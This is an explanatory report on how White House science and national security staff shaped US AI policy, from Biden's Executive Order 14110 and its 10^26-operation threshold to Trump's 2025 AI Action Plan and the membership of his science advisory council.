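Zients's office steered the work that led to the order. From spring 2023, senior officials met about AI two or three times a week, and Biden's most senior advisers regularly discussed it at their weekly Saturday strategy sessions. Zients recalled Biden telling him that they couldn't move "at a normal government pace". CNN described Zients, who had arrived that February, as steeped in the technology industry, and one official called him an "accelerator" of the work.

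Buchanan named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House official who later led the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute, as a key partner in the order. Four days before signing the order, Biden went through the final version with his aides in the Oval Office. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

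Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of government work, had supplied substantial drafts for the executive order, especially for section 4, on safety and security. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised that report in a 2024 letter demanding documents from RAND. A RAND spokesperson had given a narrower account, saying that RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions.

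Cruz's letter is openly hostile and accuses the administration of wanting to control speech, so it isn't a neutral account of what RAND did. Cruz also noted that all six recommendations a RAND official made to Congress in September 2023 appear in the order. That might reflect RAND's influence, or agreement among people who had studied the same problem. But even RAND's own account implies that outside researchers helped shape the order's most technical section.

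RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until June 2022. Cruz objected that Matheny also sat on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risks. As in the earlier dispute over Eric Schmidt's money, none of this shows that anyone slanted the advice.

### What the order asked OSTP to do

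The order gave OSTP the lead on only two tasks, one of them shared with the budget office. In most of the others, a department led the work and OSTP coordinated or gave its views.

| Task | Who led | OSTP's role | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | OSTP | Lead | 180 days |
| Priorities for hiring AI specialists | OSTP and the budget office | Joint lead | 45 days |
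| Council on agencies' use of AI | Budget office | Vice chair | 60 days |
| Review of research funders' rules on DNA screening | National security adviser and OSTP | Joint coordinator | None given |
| Technical specifications for DNA screening | Commerce Department | Coordination | 180 days |
| Guidance to agencies on using AI | Budget office | Coordination | 150 days |
| Tools to help agencies apply the safeguards | Commerce Department | Coordination | 90 days after the guidance |
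| Task force on AI hiring | Deputy chief of staff | Coordination | 45 days |
| AI diplomacy outside defence and intelligence | State Department | Coordination | None given |
| Study of AI and chemical, biological and nuclear threats | Homeland Security | Consultation | 180 days |
| National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Defense Department | Consultation, and receives the study | 120 days to sign the contract |
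| Guide for foreign AI experts | Homeland Security | Consultation | 120 days |
| Work on AI, the electric grid and climate | Energy Department | Consultation | 180 days |
| Report on AI in criminal justice | Attorney general | Consultation | 365 days |
| Request for public views on privacy rules | Budget office | Consultation | 180 days |

The DNA task suited a science office. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy part of a dangerous virus. OSTP had to work out how to identify risky sequences and how sellers should check their customers, which required knowledge of biology and coordination across many departments.

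The hiring task also mattered for later advice, because the government needs people who understand AI in order to judge it. Buchanan estimated that the administration hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. The post of chief technology officer was still empty in May 2024, when Levy asked Prabhakar about it.

Biden's order didn't ask anyone to estimate when AGI might arrive. The closest it came was directing the Energy Department, which has its own laboratories and supercomputers, to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". The order also created a White House AI Council to coordinate policy, chaired by the deputy chief of staff for policy. The OSTP director was one of 28 other listed members, who also included the secretary of agriculture and the head of the Small Business Administration.

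### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Section 4 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their most powerful models, including planned training, protection against theft and the results of safety tests. The drafters applied this to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

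The 10^26 figure counts all the operations in a training run, however long the run takes. A separate rule required owners to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that speed would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations at full capacity, or five weeks at a third of capacity. The two rules are easy to confuse. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, described 10^26 as a number of operations per second, which would make the limit millions of times higher for any real training run.

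The scientific case for counting operations comes from research on "scaling laws". In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic with him, showed that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. If this pattern holds, the size of a planned training run gives a rough idea of the model's abilities. That made computing power an attractive measure for officials, who had no other way to measure a model before a company built it.

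It is still unclear who picked the 10^26 limit. Various scholars and AI laboratories had already supported some limit of this kind, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The figure is in the section that RAND reportedly helped to draft, so it may have come from RAND, but Cruz's letter doesn't say so. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the limit was meant to catch future models, and that no publicly known model had reached it by early 2024. The drafters seem to have looked at the largest existing models and picked a round number above them.

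*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary, which is fair. The European Union took the same approach in its AI Act but set the limit ten times lower, at 10^25, which supports the criticism. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the computing power behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a tenfold increase takes only about 20 months.

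A better objection is that computing power doesn't measure danger very well. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said developers were already doing more with smaller models. Companies also report their own totals, which outsiders can mostly only estimate. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, accepted that the measure was imperfect but thought it was the best available, and argued that its flaws were a poor reason to do nothing.

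Aguirre has the stronger case about this order, because a company that passed the limit only had to report. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. Under Biden's order, a company could have trained the model and told the Commerce Department. Hooker's criticism would be far more serious if a government used the same number to ban models or to declare smaller ones safe.

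The drafters treated the number as temporary. The commerce secretary was supposed to replace it and keep updating it, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. OSTP wasn't on that list, although the choice of number was one of the most scientific questions in the order. Meanwhile, other lawmakers and officials started to copy the number. A California bill combined it with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and a later federal framework proposed requirements for models above it.

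*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about two publicly available models had passed the 10^26 limit by April 2025, and predicts that between 45 and 148 will have passed it by the end of 2028. The limit therefore covered only a few of the largest models at first, roughly as its drafters wanted, but it would have covered many more within a few years.

This was the clearest case under Biden of a view about AI's future becoming policy. The drafters had to assume that bigger training runs would produce more capable models and that some of these might be dangerous, but they didn't have to decide whether or when bigger runs would lead to AGI.

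### Political staff who knew the technology

The people in Biden's White House who cared most about computing power were political and national security staff. Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had studied AI and cyber operations, arrived in 2021 as one of a small group that also included Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview with Schneider, he said the group already believed that computing power would determine who led in AI, though it couldn't prove this. He had made the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, drawing on the scaling laws.

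The group spent 2021 and 2022 working on limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which the administration introduced in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them when most of the White House was focused on COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan also credited Reed and Biden with protecting the group's work. So even before Prabhakar opened her laptop in the Oval Office, a technical judgment about where AI was heading had shaped one of Biden's biggest decisions on China.

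The usual contrast between scientists and political staff doesn't fit these people well. Buchanan was there to advance the president's policies, but he based his advice on research and says technical knowledge gave him much of his influence. Some people thought he was too academic. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were dealing with practice. Buchanan wanted the strictest possible controls, and Sullivan had to weigh them against other interests.

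Zients knew the technology business and how to make the government move quickly. Reed's public comments are mostly about how AI might harm people, such as through scams that use a cloned voice. Neither seems to have provided technical forecasts, but they controlled the meetings where such forecasts could have had an effect.

Buchanan has an interest in this account, since he was describing his own success and told Schneider that he now advises Anthropic and other companies. The chip controls don't show that he had persuaded Biden about AGI. He said they made sense without any assumption about AGI, because China could use the same chips to work on nuclear weapons and break codes.

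Buchanan's route into the White House has also drawn criticism. Matheny brought him in on loan from a Georgetown research centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan published his views on computing power before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have adopted them to please its investors.

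### The national security memorandum

Order 14110 put Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, in charge of preparing the memorandum. The section that assigned the work doesn't mention OSTP. Buchanan was working on the memorandum in June 2024 and said that was why he missed that month's G7 summit. The staff had until 26 July to submit a proposed text, and Biden signed the final version in October.

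The order required the memorandum to guide the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, set safeguards for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and respond to the ways adversaries might use the technology. Buchanan remembered a line near the beginning to the effect that a shift was taking place within AI as well as towards it. He wanted it there because officials would tell him their agencies had worked on AI since the 1980s. He meant that the new models were different and improving quickly, and that agencies had to be able to use each one soon after its release.

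That is close to a feasibility judgment, and it reached the president through national security staff. Buchanan told Haddad that AI was also a frequent topic in the president's daily brief, the classified summary that intelligence officials prepare each morning. If anyone was regularly telling Biden how near China was to more powerful AI, they were probably doing so in that brief, which the public can't read and OSTP doesn't write.

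### What Trump revoked

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its reporting requirement, the 10^26 threshold and Reed's AI Council. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order still showed that a government could run such a reporting system, though nobody had tested how accurate the figures would be if a company tried to cheat.

The Blueprint and the companies' commitments had no legal force, so there was nothing to repeal. The AI Safety Institute survived under other names. Buchanan and his colleagues left office about three months after Biden signed the national security memorandum, and in late 2025 Buchanan said he didn't know what had happened to it. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress pass more permanent legislation.

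## How the 2025 AI Action Plan was drafted

The Trump administration took six months to write the AI Action Plan, its replacement for Biden's AI order. The plan, released on 23 July 2025, lists roughly 100 actions for federal agencies, on subjects from the electricity grid to faked evidence in court. OSTP led the writing, and Dean Ball, an adviser there, was in charge of the text for most of the drafting. Ball expected enormously useful AI by 2030 at the latest, but the plan doesn't mention AGI.

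### A job for three officials

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave three officials 180 days to send him an action plan. The order (Federal Register, 2025) lists the president's science adviser first, then the special adviser for AI and crypto, and then the national security adviser. Kratsios and the investor David Sacks held the first two posts. By the time the plan came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was also acting national security adviser.

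This put the science adviser in a much stronger position than under Biden, whose 2023 order gave OSTP the lead on only two tasks. The three officials had to coordinate with Trump's economic and domestic policy advisers and the budget director. Kratsios and the national security adviser, but not Sacks, had formal authority to decide which agencies to involve.

Trump also set the plan's goal in the order, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The three officials had to find ways to reach it. Nobody asked them to judge what AI would be able to do in five years or whether anyone could build AGI, though they were free to do so.

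Kratsios described the early discussions in *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, a week after the plan's release. During the transition, Trump's team had debated whether to write another AI strategy. They settled on a list of actions because they wanted agencies to start work quickly.

### Ten thousand comments

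OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked the public what the plan should contain. More than 10,000 people and organisations replied, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kratsios had wondered whether anyone would notice a request from an office that few people had heard of. He said those who answered included AI companies, big financial firms, civil society groups and Hollywood stars.

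Ball read many of the comments. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving the government, he said that a lot of them were helpful and a small number were extremely useful. Some of the best were detailed proposals on electricity for data centres, a subject he was still learning about. The finished plan has a separate heading for the electricity grid.

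Other groups had less success. Dairy farmers' organisations raised points about AI that Ball said he would never have thought of, and he wanted a section on agriculture. He dropped it because he couldn't find enough proposals he was confident in, so farming appears mainly as an example in recommendations about other things. Hollywood actors also wrote in, but the plan contains nothing about copyright, one of the main disputes between performers and AI companies.

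CSET found many of the respondents' recommendations in the plan, but a recommendation can match the plan without having influenced it. Ball did most of his research before he joined the White House, and he estimated that he met hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, to discuss ideas for the plan. A company might have asked in writing for something he already wanted, or persuaded him in a meeting that left no public record.

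It is just as hard to tell why an idea is missing from the plan. Ball kept to actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and money, so a good proposal that needed a new law would have been left out even if it had wide support.

### What Dean Ball wrote

Ball joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, nearly three months after Trump signed the order. He had worked at think tanks for ten years and had started an AI newsletter in January 2024. Soon after Trump's election, he published a list of policies he thought the new administration should adopt, and people about to join the administration contacted him.

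Kratsios offered Dean Ball a job, but OSTP's budget is so small that it took months to work out how to hire him. Ball described this in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

OSTP had been in charge of the draft since the administration's first few days. Ball told Statecraft that he "held the pen" for the vast majority of the process. In Washington, the person who holds the pen decides what to do when agencies' comments conflict. Ball can't have done this before April, so he probably meant the drafting, not the whole six months.

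By late April, about two weeks after Ball arrived, the draft was already around 75% similar to the final version. That pace is plausible if he came with his ideas worked out, but he may also have started from colleagues' notes or drafts. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he wasn't the plan's only author, though he had a lot of control over its content and style, and that he checked his approach with more senior officials.

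Some of the ideas clearly came from other people. Kratsios traced the plan's export programme, which would sell other countries American chips, models and software as a package, to his own work in Trump's first term. He had spent much of that term trying to talk foreign ministers out of using equipment from China's Huawei, and had found that the United States had no convenient package to offer them.

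Sacks's contribution is harder to identify. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, he stressed the interests of American workers and the need to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". The plan's introduction includes similar principles about protecting workers and keeping AI free of ideological bias. Sacks may have contributed these principles, or he may just have been describing the finished plan.

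Ball told Statecraft that he wasn't technical enough to know what was feasible for checking the location of advanced chips, and the plan only recommends that officials explore the idea. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that working at the White House hadn't taught him much more about what went on inside the leading AI companies than his interviewer already knew. If so, he drafted the plan without special knowledge of models that the companies hadn't yet released.

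Ball had little time to learn more once he was in the White House. He advised future staff to arrive with their policies already worked out, because they would be too busy to develop them there. He estimated that the chief of staff plans about ten days ahead. If his experience is typical, views about AGI in White House documents will usually have been brought in from outside.

### Clearance in pieces

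For clearance, Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it rather than the whole plan, so between 20 and 40 small reviews ran at the same time. An agency named in one of five recommendations under a heading received all five. The Commerce Department was named so often that it saw nearly the whole plan.

White House offices had the complete text of the plan about a month before its release. The agencies got it at the last minute and had to approve only their own parts.

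Ball limited the number of readers to reduce the chance of a leak, because officials often leak an idea in order to kill it. He also worried that comments from across the government would squash some of the more interesting proposals. He was free to choose the process because the plan consists only of recommendations, and Trump never signed it. The three executive orders that Trump signed alongside it are binding and went through the traditional process.

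Ball also used AI models to simulate the agencies' objections before he sent them anything, so he could change the text or prepare an answer. The real reviews took about two and a half months, and he often visited agencies in person. He said their comments were almost always constructive. In late May, Rubio reorganised the NSC, and many of its AI projects passed to Ball by default. He estimated that OSTP had only 25 or 30 people when he left.

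The drawback of Ball's method was that few government scientists could question the plan as a whole. A computer scientist at the NSF might have corrected a recommendation on research funding, but probably would not have seen the passages on electricity or weapons in time to ask whether all three assumed the same rate of AI progress. Full clearance might well have weakened some good ideas, as Ball feared, but it would also have let the government's own experts ask how far and how soon the drafters expected AI to advance.

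The 180-day deadline for sending the plan to Trump fell on 22 July. The White House released the plan the next day, so it may have reached him on time. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and five cabinet secretaries took part in the launch.

### OSTP's share of the work

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Each part sets out aims and recommends actions under each one. Ball put the total at more than 90 actions. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, counted 103 in its audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

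OSTP appears by name in seven of them and leads three:

- asking businesses and the public which federal rules hold back AI, and working with agencies to act on the answers
- writing a new strategic plan for federal AI research
- finding a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers

OSTP also shares the lead with the Commerce Department and the NSC on exploring location checks for advanced chips. It has a smaller role in creating a financial market for computing power, gathering intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and sharing information about security flaws in AI systems.

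Two more actions go to the National Science and Technology Council, whose committees OSTP staff mostly run. The council is to recommend quality standards for the scientific data used to train AI and explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land.

By comparison, 17 of the recommendations (one of which appears twice) involve CAISI, as the Commerce Department's unit for testing frontier models was then called. OSTP's staff wrote a plan that gives another office much of the technical work on frontier AI. This was sensible, because OSTP has no laboratories, but it also means that OSTP gets much of the government's evidence about how capable AI is becoming second-hand from Commerce.

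### No AGI and no date

The plan never uses the terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI" or "superintelligence", and it doesn't forecast when AI will match people at most intellectual work. The nearest thing to a date is "in the near future", which appears twice in passages about the most powerful models. The plan also sets no deadlines for its recommendations, although Ball told Statecraft that the parts of executive orders that get carried out are the ones with deadlines.

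*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* does not specify an end point for the race. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so a country could win without anyone ever building AGI.

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the team left out the long-term questions because it couldn't answer them and pretending to would have been a poor use of its time. He also considers AGI a nebulous idea. In his view, true AGI would need to be as flexible as a person and learn from as few examples, and he didn't know that anyone was especially close to building it.

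But he was confident that somebody would build a less human and still extremely useful kind of AI between 2027 and 2030. He compared it to a Boeing 737, which needs a long runway and can't land on a branch like a bird, but is highly useful.

The administration had rough dates in mind. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, which Ball noted is close to many forecasts for advanced AI. Staff working on electricity for data centres usually heard dates between 2028 and 2030. They could plan around those years without agreeing on what AI would be able to do by then. According to Ball, a good number of officials expected AI to transform society and a good number thought it would peter out. A date for AGI would have been hard for both groups to accept.

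Leaving out a forecast was reasonable for most of the plan, since an agency can publish guidelines on testing models without knowing when AGI will arrive. The omission is a bigger weakness in the recommendations on electricity, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build and the country would need them much less urgently if progress in AI stalled. The drafters recommended building them without explaining how much progress they assumed.

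### What the drafters assumed about advanced AI

Some parts of the plan depend on a view of where AI is going. The drafters acknowledged that frontier models are "poorly understood" and that their developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. They recommended that DARPA, Prabhakar's former agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), control (keeping a model within set limits) and robustness against deliberate attacks.

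The drafters wanted this work done because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. Researchers who worry about AGI want much the same work done, but the drafters' reason doesn't depend on AGI being possible.

The AI Action Plan also describes large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a "paradigm shift" and states that future breakthroughs might change AI just as much. It calls for the new research plan to prioritize finding such breakthroughs. This suggests the drafters weren't relying entirely on bigger versions of existing models, though they didn't estimate how likely a breakthrough was.

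The AI Action Plan says that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It adds that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will have before long. This is a useful way to forecast because officials can test American models much more easily than secret Chinese ones, but it stops working if a Chinese company makes a major breakthrough first.

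Two other recommendations would help in that case. Under the first, CAISI and national security agencies would compare the capabilities of American and rival systems and assess the state of the international competition. Under the second, the intelligence agencies would work with the Energy Department, CAISI, the NSC and OSTP to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects. If China were close to AGI, OSTP's director would probably find out from that intelligence. Ball told Statecraft that the second recommendation was one of the hardest to carry out, and that he had barely worked with the intelligence agencies himself.

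The AI Action Plan was less consistent about jobs. Its introduction promised that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it, but a few pages later the plan recommended retraining people who lose their jobs to AI and planning for "a range of potential AI impact levels". The second approach is better because nobody knew how many jobs AI would replace.

Kratsios told CSIS that the plan included existential risk but that it was "not front and center", and he accused the Biden administration of being obsessed with it. The word "existential" isn't in the plan, and Kratsios seems to have meant the passages on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which his interviewer had just asked about. For many AI researchers, the main existential risk is that people lose control of a very capable system. The plan touches on that only by recommending research on control.

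### Did industry shape the plan?

*White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reported critics' complaint that the plan favoured the big technology companies. The critics had some grounds for this, since the drafters recommended faster permits for data centres and less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws.

The launch added to the impression that the plan was close to industry. The Hill and Valley Forum and the *All-In* podcast hosted it, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, and Sacks is one of the podcast's presenters. The White House also published a collection of praise from businesses, which The American Presidency Project has preserved, including statements from the chip designer Arm and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives.

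The drafters defended deregulation mainly by arguing that it helps small companies. Kratsios argued at CSIS that conflicting state laws are hardest on start-ups, because a company worth trillions of dollars can afford the lawyers to deal with them. In the plan, the drafters quoted Vance's claim that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Kratsios also emphasised that the public comments had come from all walks of life.

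The argument about small companies is fair for state laws but not for data centres, because start-ups rarely build large ones and the companies that do are some of the richest in the world. But the drafters also wanted to give academics and start-ups better access to computing power. They also recommended new export controls on parts for chipmaking machines, which are hard to explain as a favour to the companies that sell those parts.

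AI companies also disagree with one another, so the plan couldn't have pleased all of them. The plan encouraged models that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic has since become a leading opponent of such models, the Wilson Center reports, while Nvidia leads an alliance of companies that support them.

The companies probably didn't have to lobby very hard. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that one of the plan's key ideas is that the private sector will build both the technology and much of what society needs to adapt to it. Someone who believes that will support many of the policies AI companies want without being lobbied. People outside the industry share this view too. According to the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, the plan's supporters included Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

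### What OSTP had done by August 2026

Ball announced his departure on 11 August 2025, less than three weeks after the plan came out. One of his reasons was that the next stage needed people who were good at getting agencies to act, and he thought he was better at writing. OSTP can't order an agency to carry out a recommendation, so its staff have to persuade the agency or, if that fails, ask the White House chief of staff to step in.

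Before a hearing in January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) asked how OSTP was coordinating work on the plan. According to the Wilson Center, Kratsios testified that the White House was coordinating it across the government. He summed up the plan as three priorities (removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology), which did not include understanding and controlling advanced AI.

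The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence as of 27 August 2026. It judged that the administration had completed a public administrative output for seven, partly carried out 54, and was working on another nine. It couldn't verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. Most of the evidence was documents and announcements, and much less of it showed that anyone had trained workers or finished building anything.

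| OSTP's task | Its role | Wilson Center's finding, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which federal rules hold back AI, and act on the answers | Lead | Request issued in September 2025 |
| Strategic plan for federal AI research | Lead | Not discussed |
| Information sharing between DNA sellers | Lead | No such system found |
| Location checks for advanced chips | Joint lead | Not discussed |
| Financial market for computing power | Contributor | No federal market |
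| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Contributor | Not discussed |
| Sharing information about AI security flaws | Coordination | Not discussed |

The request about federal rules was the easiest task OSTP led, because the office could start it by publishing a notice. Ball hoped it would identify rules that are outdated because they assume a human must do the work. He gave the example of requiring a person to inspect a construction site that a drone could monitor continuously. Changing such rules takes much longer than asking about them and depends on the agencies that wrote them.

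OSTP had made less visible progress on DNA screening, which it had also worked on under Biden. Federally funded life scientists must still buy DNA from suppliers that attest to following the 2024 framework's screening practices. But the auditors found no OSTP-led system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers, though they noted that some biosecurity work may not be public.

Private companies have started to make some of the changes the drafters wanted in the market for computing power. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to create platforms for financing computing power.

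Of OSTP's tasks, writing the research plan would reveal the most about its scientific judgment. The office has to decide which new approaches to AI deserve federal money and how much of the effort should go into understanding and controlling the resulting systems. Those choices would be difficult to make well without some view of how close today's methods are to AGI.

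## The president's council of science advisers under Biden and Trump

OSTP's staff can get help from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose unpaid members the president appoints, nearly all from outside the government. Most of Biden's members were university scientists. Trump named his first 13 members in March 2026, of whom 12 were business executives or investors and one was a university physicist. In October 2026 Trump's task force on AI agreed to ask the council for a report on the technology's risks. The report's announced subjects don't include when artificial general intelligence might arrive.

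### How the council works

George H. W. Bush created the first President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 1990, and every president since has had one. A president sets up the council by executive order and can abolish it the same way. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with Executive Order 14177, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). Under the order, the council advises the president on science, technology, education and innovation policy.

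Trump's order allows the council up to 24 members. The science adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto hold two of the seats and co-chair the council. The president appoints the other members from outside the federal government, without a Senate vote. Biden's Executive Order 14007 had set the limit at 26, but he later raised it and appointed 30 members.

The president or the co-chairs can give the council a question. Kratsios and his co-chair could therefore ask the members when they expect AGI without a request from Trump. Agencies must provide scientific information when the co-chairs request it, as far as the law allows, and members can get security clearances to work on classified subjects. The Energy Department pays the council's costs.

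OSTP's staff do much of the council's daily work. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), a notice of a public meeting that July, lists an official with an OSTP email address as the contact. This official was the council's "designated federal officer", who by law must approve and attend each meeting.

The co-chairs run the meetings and can return to a subject over several months. Frances Arnold, a chemist and one of Biden's three co-chairs, opened the July meeting by explaining that its two sessions on the future of research continued a discussion from May (PCAST, 2024).

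For a full report, a small group of members usually interviews experts and writes a draft. The group can meet in private because it reports to the council rather than directly to the president. The whole council then discusses the draft and votes on it at a public meeting, which the government must announce in advance in the Federal Register. The approved report goes to the president with a covering letter, and the White House normally publishes it.

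The council's outside members vote on its reports in public, so White House aides have less chance to soften them than they do a memo that goes through clearance. The co-chairs have most of their influence earlier, when they choose the question and the people who will work on it. Nobody has to reply to a report after the president receives it. OSTP can use the recommendations in its yearly budget memo, take them to an agency, or ignore them.

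### Biden's scientists

Biden announced the 30 members of his council in September 2021. Twenty of them belonged to the National Academies, which elect leading American scientists, engineers and doctors. By April 2024 the council had 28 members, according to PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024). They included the mathematician Terence Tao and the astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter. Of the three co-chairs, only Prabhakar worked for the government. The other two, Arnold and the geophysicist Maria Zuber, worked at the California Institute of Technology and MIT, according to PCAST's roster.

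Few of these advisers specialized in AI. The clearest exceptions were Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had done AI research for decades, and William Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use.

Twenty of the council's members belonged to the National Academies, which elect people for past work in every field of science. A great climate scientist may know no more about AGI than a well-read journalist. The council's main strength was that most of its members were used to questioning weak evidence and had little money at stake in the advice they gave.

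### Trump's executives

Trump left the council dormant for nearly three years in his first term (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*). He acted much earlier for his second term, choosing David Sacks to lead the council in December 2024, before taking office. But he didn't name any outside members until 14 months after he signed the order establishing the council.

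On 19 February 2026, Foushee (2026), a Democratic representative from North Carolina, and colleagues in Congress wrote to Kratsios and Sacks about the delay and asked for a formal report on the council's plans. They complained that there were no recent public records of its progress or membership, and pointed out that the administration's list of its 2025 science and technology achievements didn't mention PCAST.

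Trump named the first 13 members five weeks later, though the letter may not have prompted this. The only university scientist among them was John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, compared the list with earlier councils and found that it differed sharply from them, even from the council in Trump's first term.

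| | Trump, first term | Biden | Trump, second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members counted | 15 | 28 (April 2024) | 13 (March 2026), plus the co-chairs |
| University scientists | 8 | More than half | 1 |
| Serving company chief executives | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Leadership | OSTP director | OSTP director and two university scientists | OSTP director and David Sacks |
| Time from inauguration to first members | Nearly 3 years | 8 months | 14 months |

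Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but mostly heads of research or chief technology officers. Nvidia's representative on Biden's council, for example, was Dally, its chief scientist, while on Trump's it is Jensen Huang, its chief executive. Huang probably knows more about what Nvidia's customers plan to buy and Dally more about how the technology works, and a president would want both kinds of knowledge when making a judgment about AGI.

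Some of the executives on Trump's council trained as researchers. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD and also sat on Biden's council, has a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear energy companies, also have MIT doctorates. But none of the council's 13 members is an academic AI researcher, and none is known for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

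Biden's White House promoted the breadth of its council, whose expertise ranged from agriculture to social science. Trump's appointments signal an emphasis on AI and quantum technology, according to *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, a notice from the American Educational Research Association. Narrowing the council's focus could make it better at judging AI if it included the right specialists, but Trump has appointed few people who study AI or quantum technology.

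Trump still had nine seats to fill, and the White House promised more appointments "in the near future". In late October, the council's official page, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2026), referred to Trump's appointment of the "first members", but it is unclear from that wording how many have joined since.

Unless Trump has amended Order 14177, Sacks seems to owe his place as co-chair more to the president's wishes than to the rules. Under the order as Trump signed it, the AI and crypto adviser is the second co-chair, and outside members can only be vice chairs. The White House confirmed Sacks as co-chair on 25 March 2026, and a senior adviser said he would keep his job as AI and crypto adviser, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. He left that job the next day, the Revolving Door Project noted,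 but stayed on as co-chair.

### Who gains from the advice

The main objection to Trump's council is that many of its members would make money from the policies they might recommend. At least eight of the 13 have ties to companies that earn large sums from AI or invest large sums in it, and two more are developing power plants that could supply data centres.

| Member | Position in March 2026 | Interest in AI |
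|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in AI companies |
| Sergey Brin | Former president, Alphabet | Google's parent company develops frontier models |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair, Oracle | Cloud computing |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell | Servers for data centres |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Nuclear power that data centres could buy |
| Fred Ehrsam | Chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up | No obvious direct interest |
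| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman, Oracle | Cloud computing |
| David Friedberg | Former chief executive, The Climate Corporation | No obvious direct interest |
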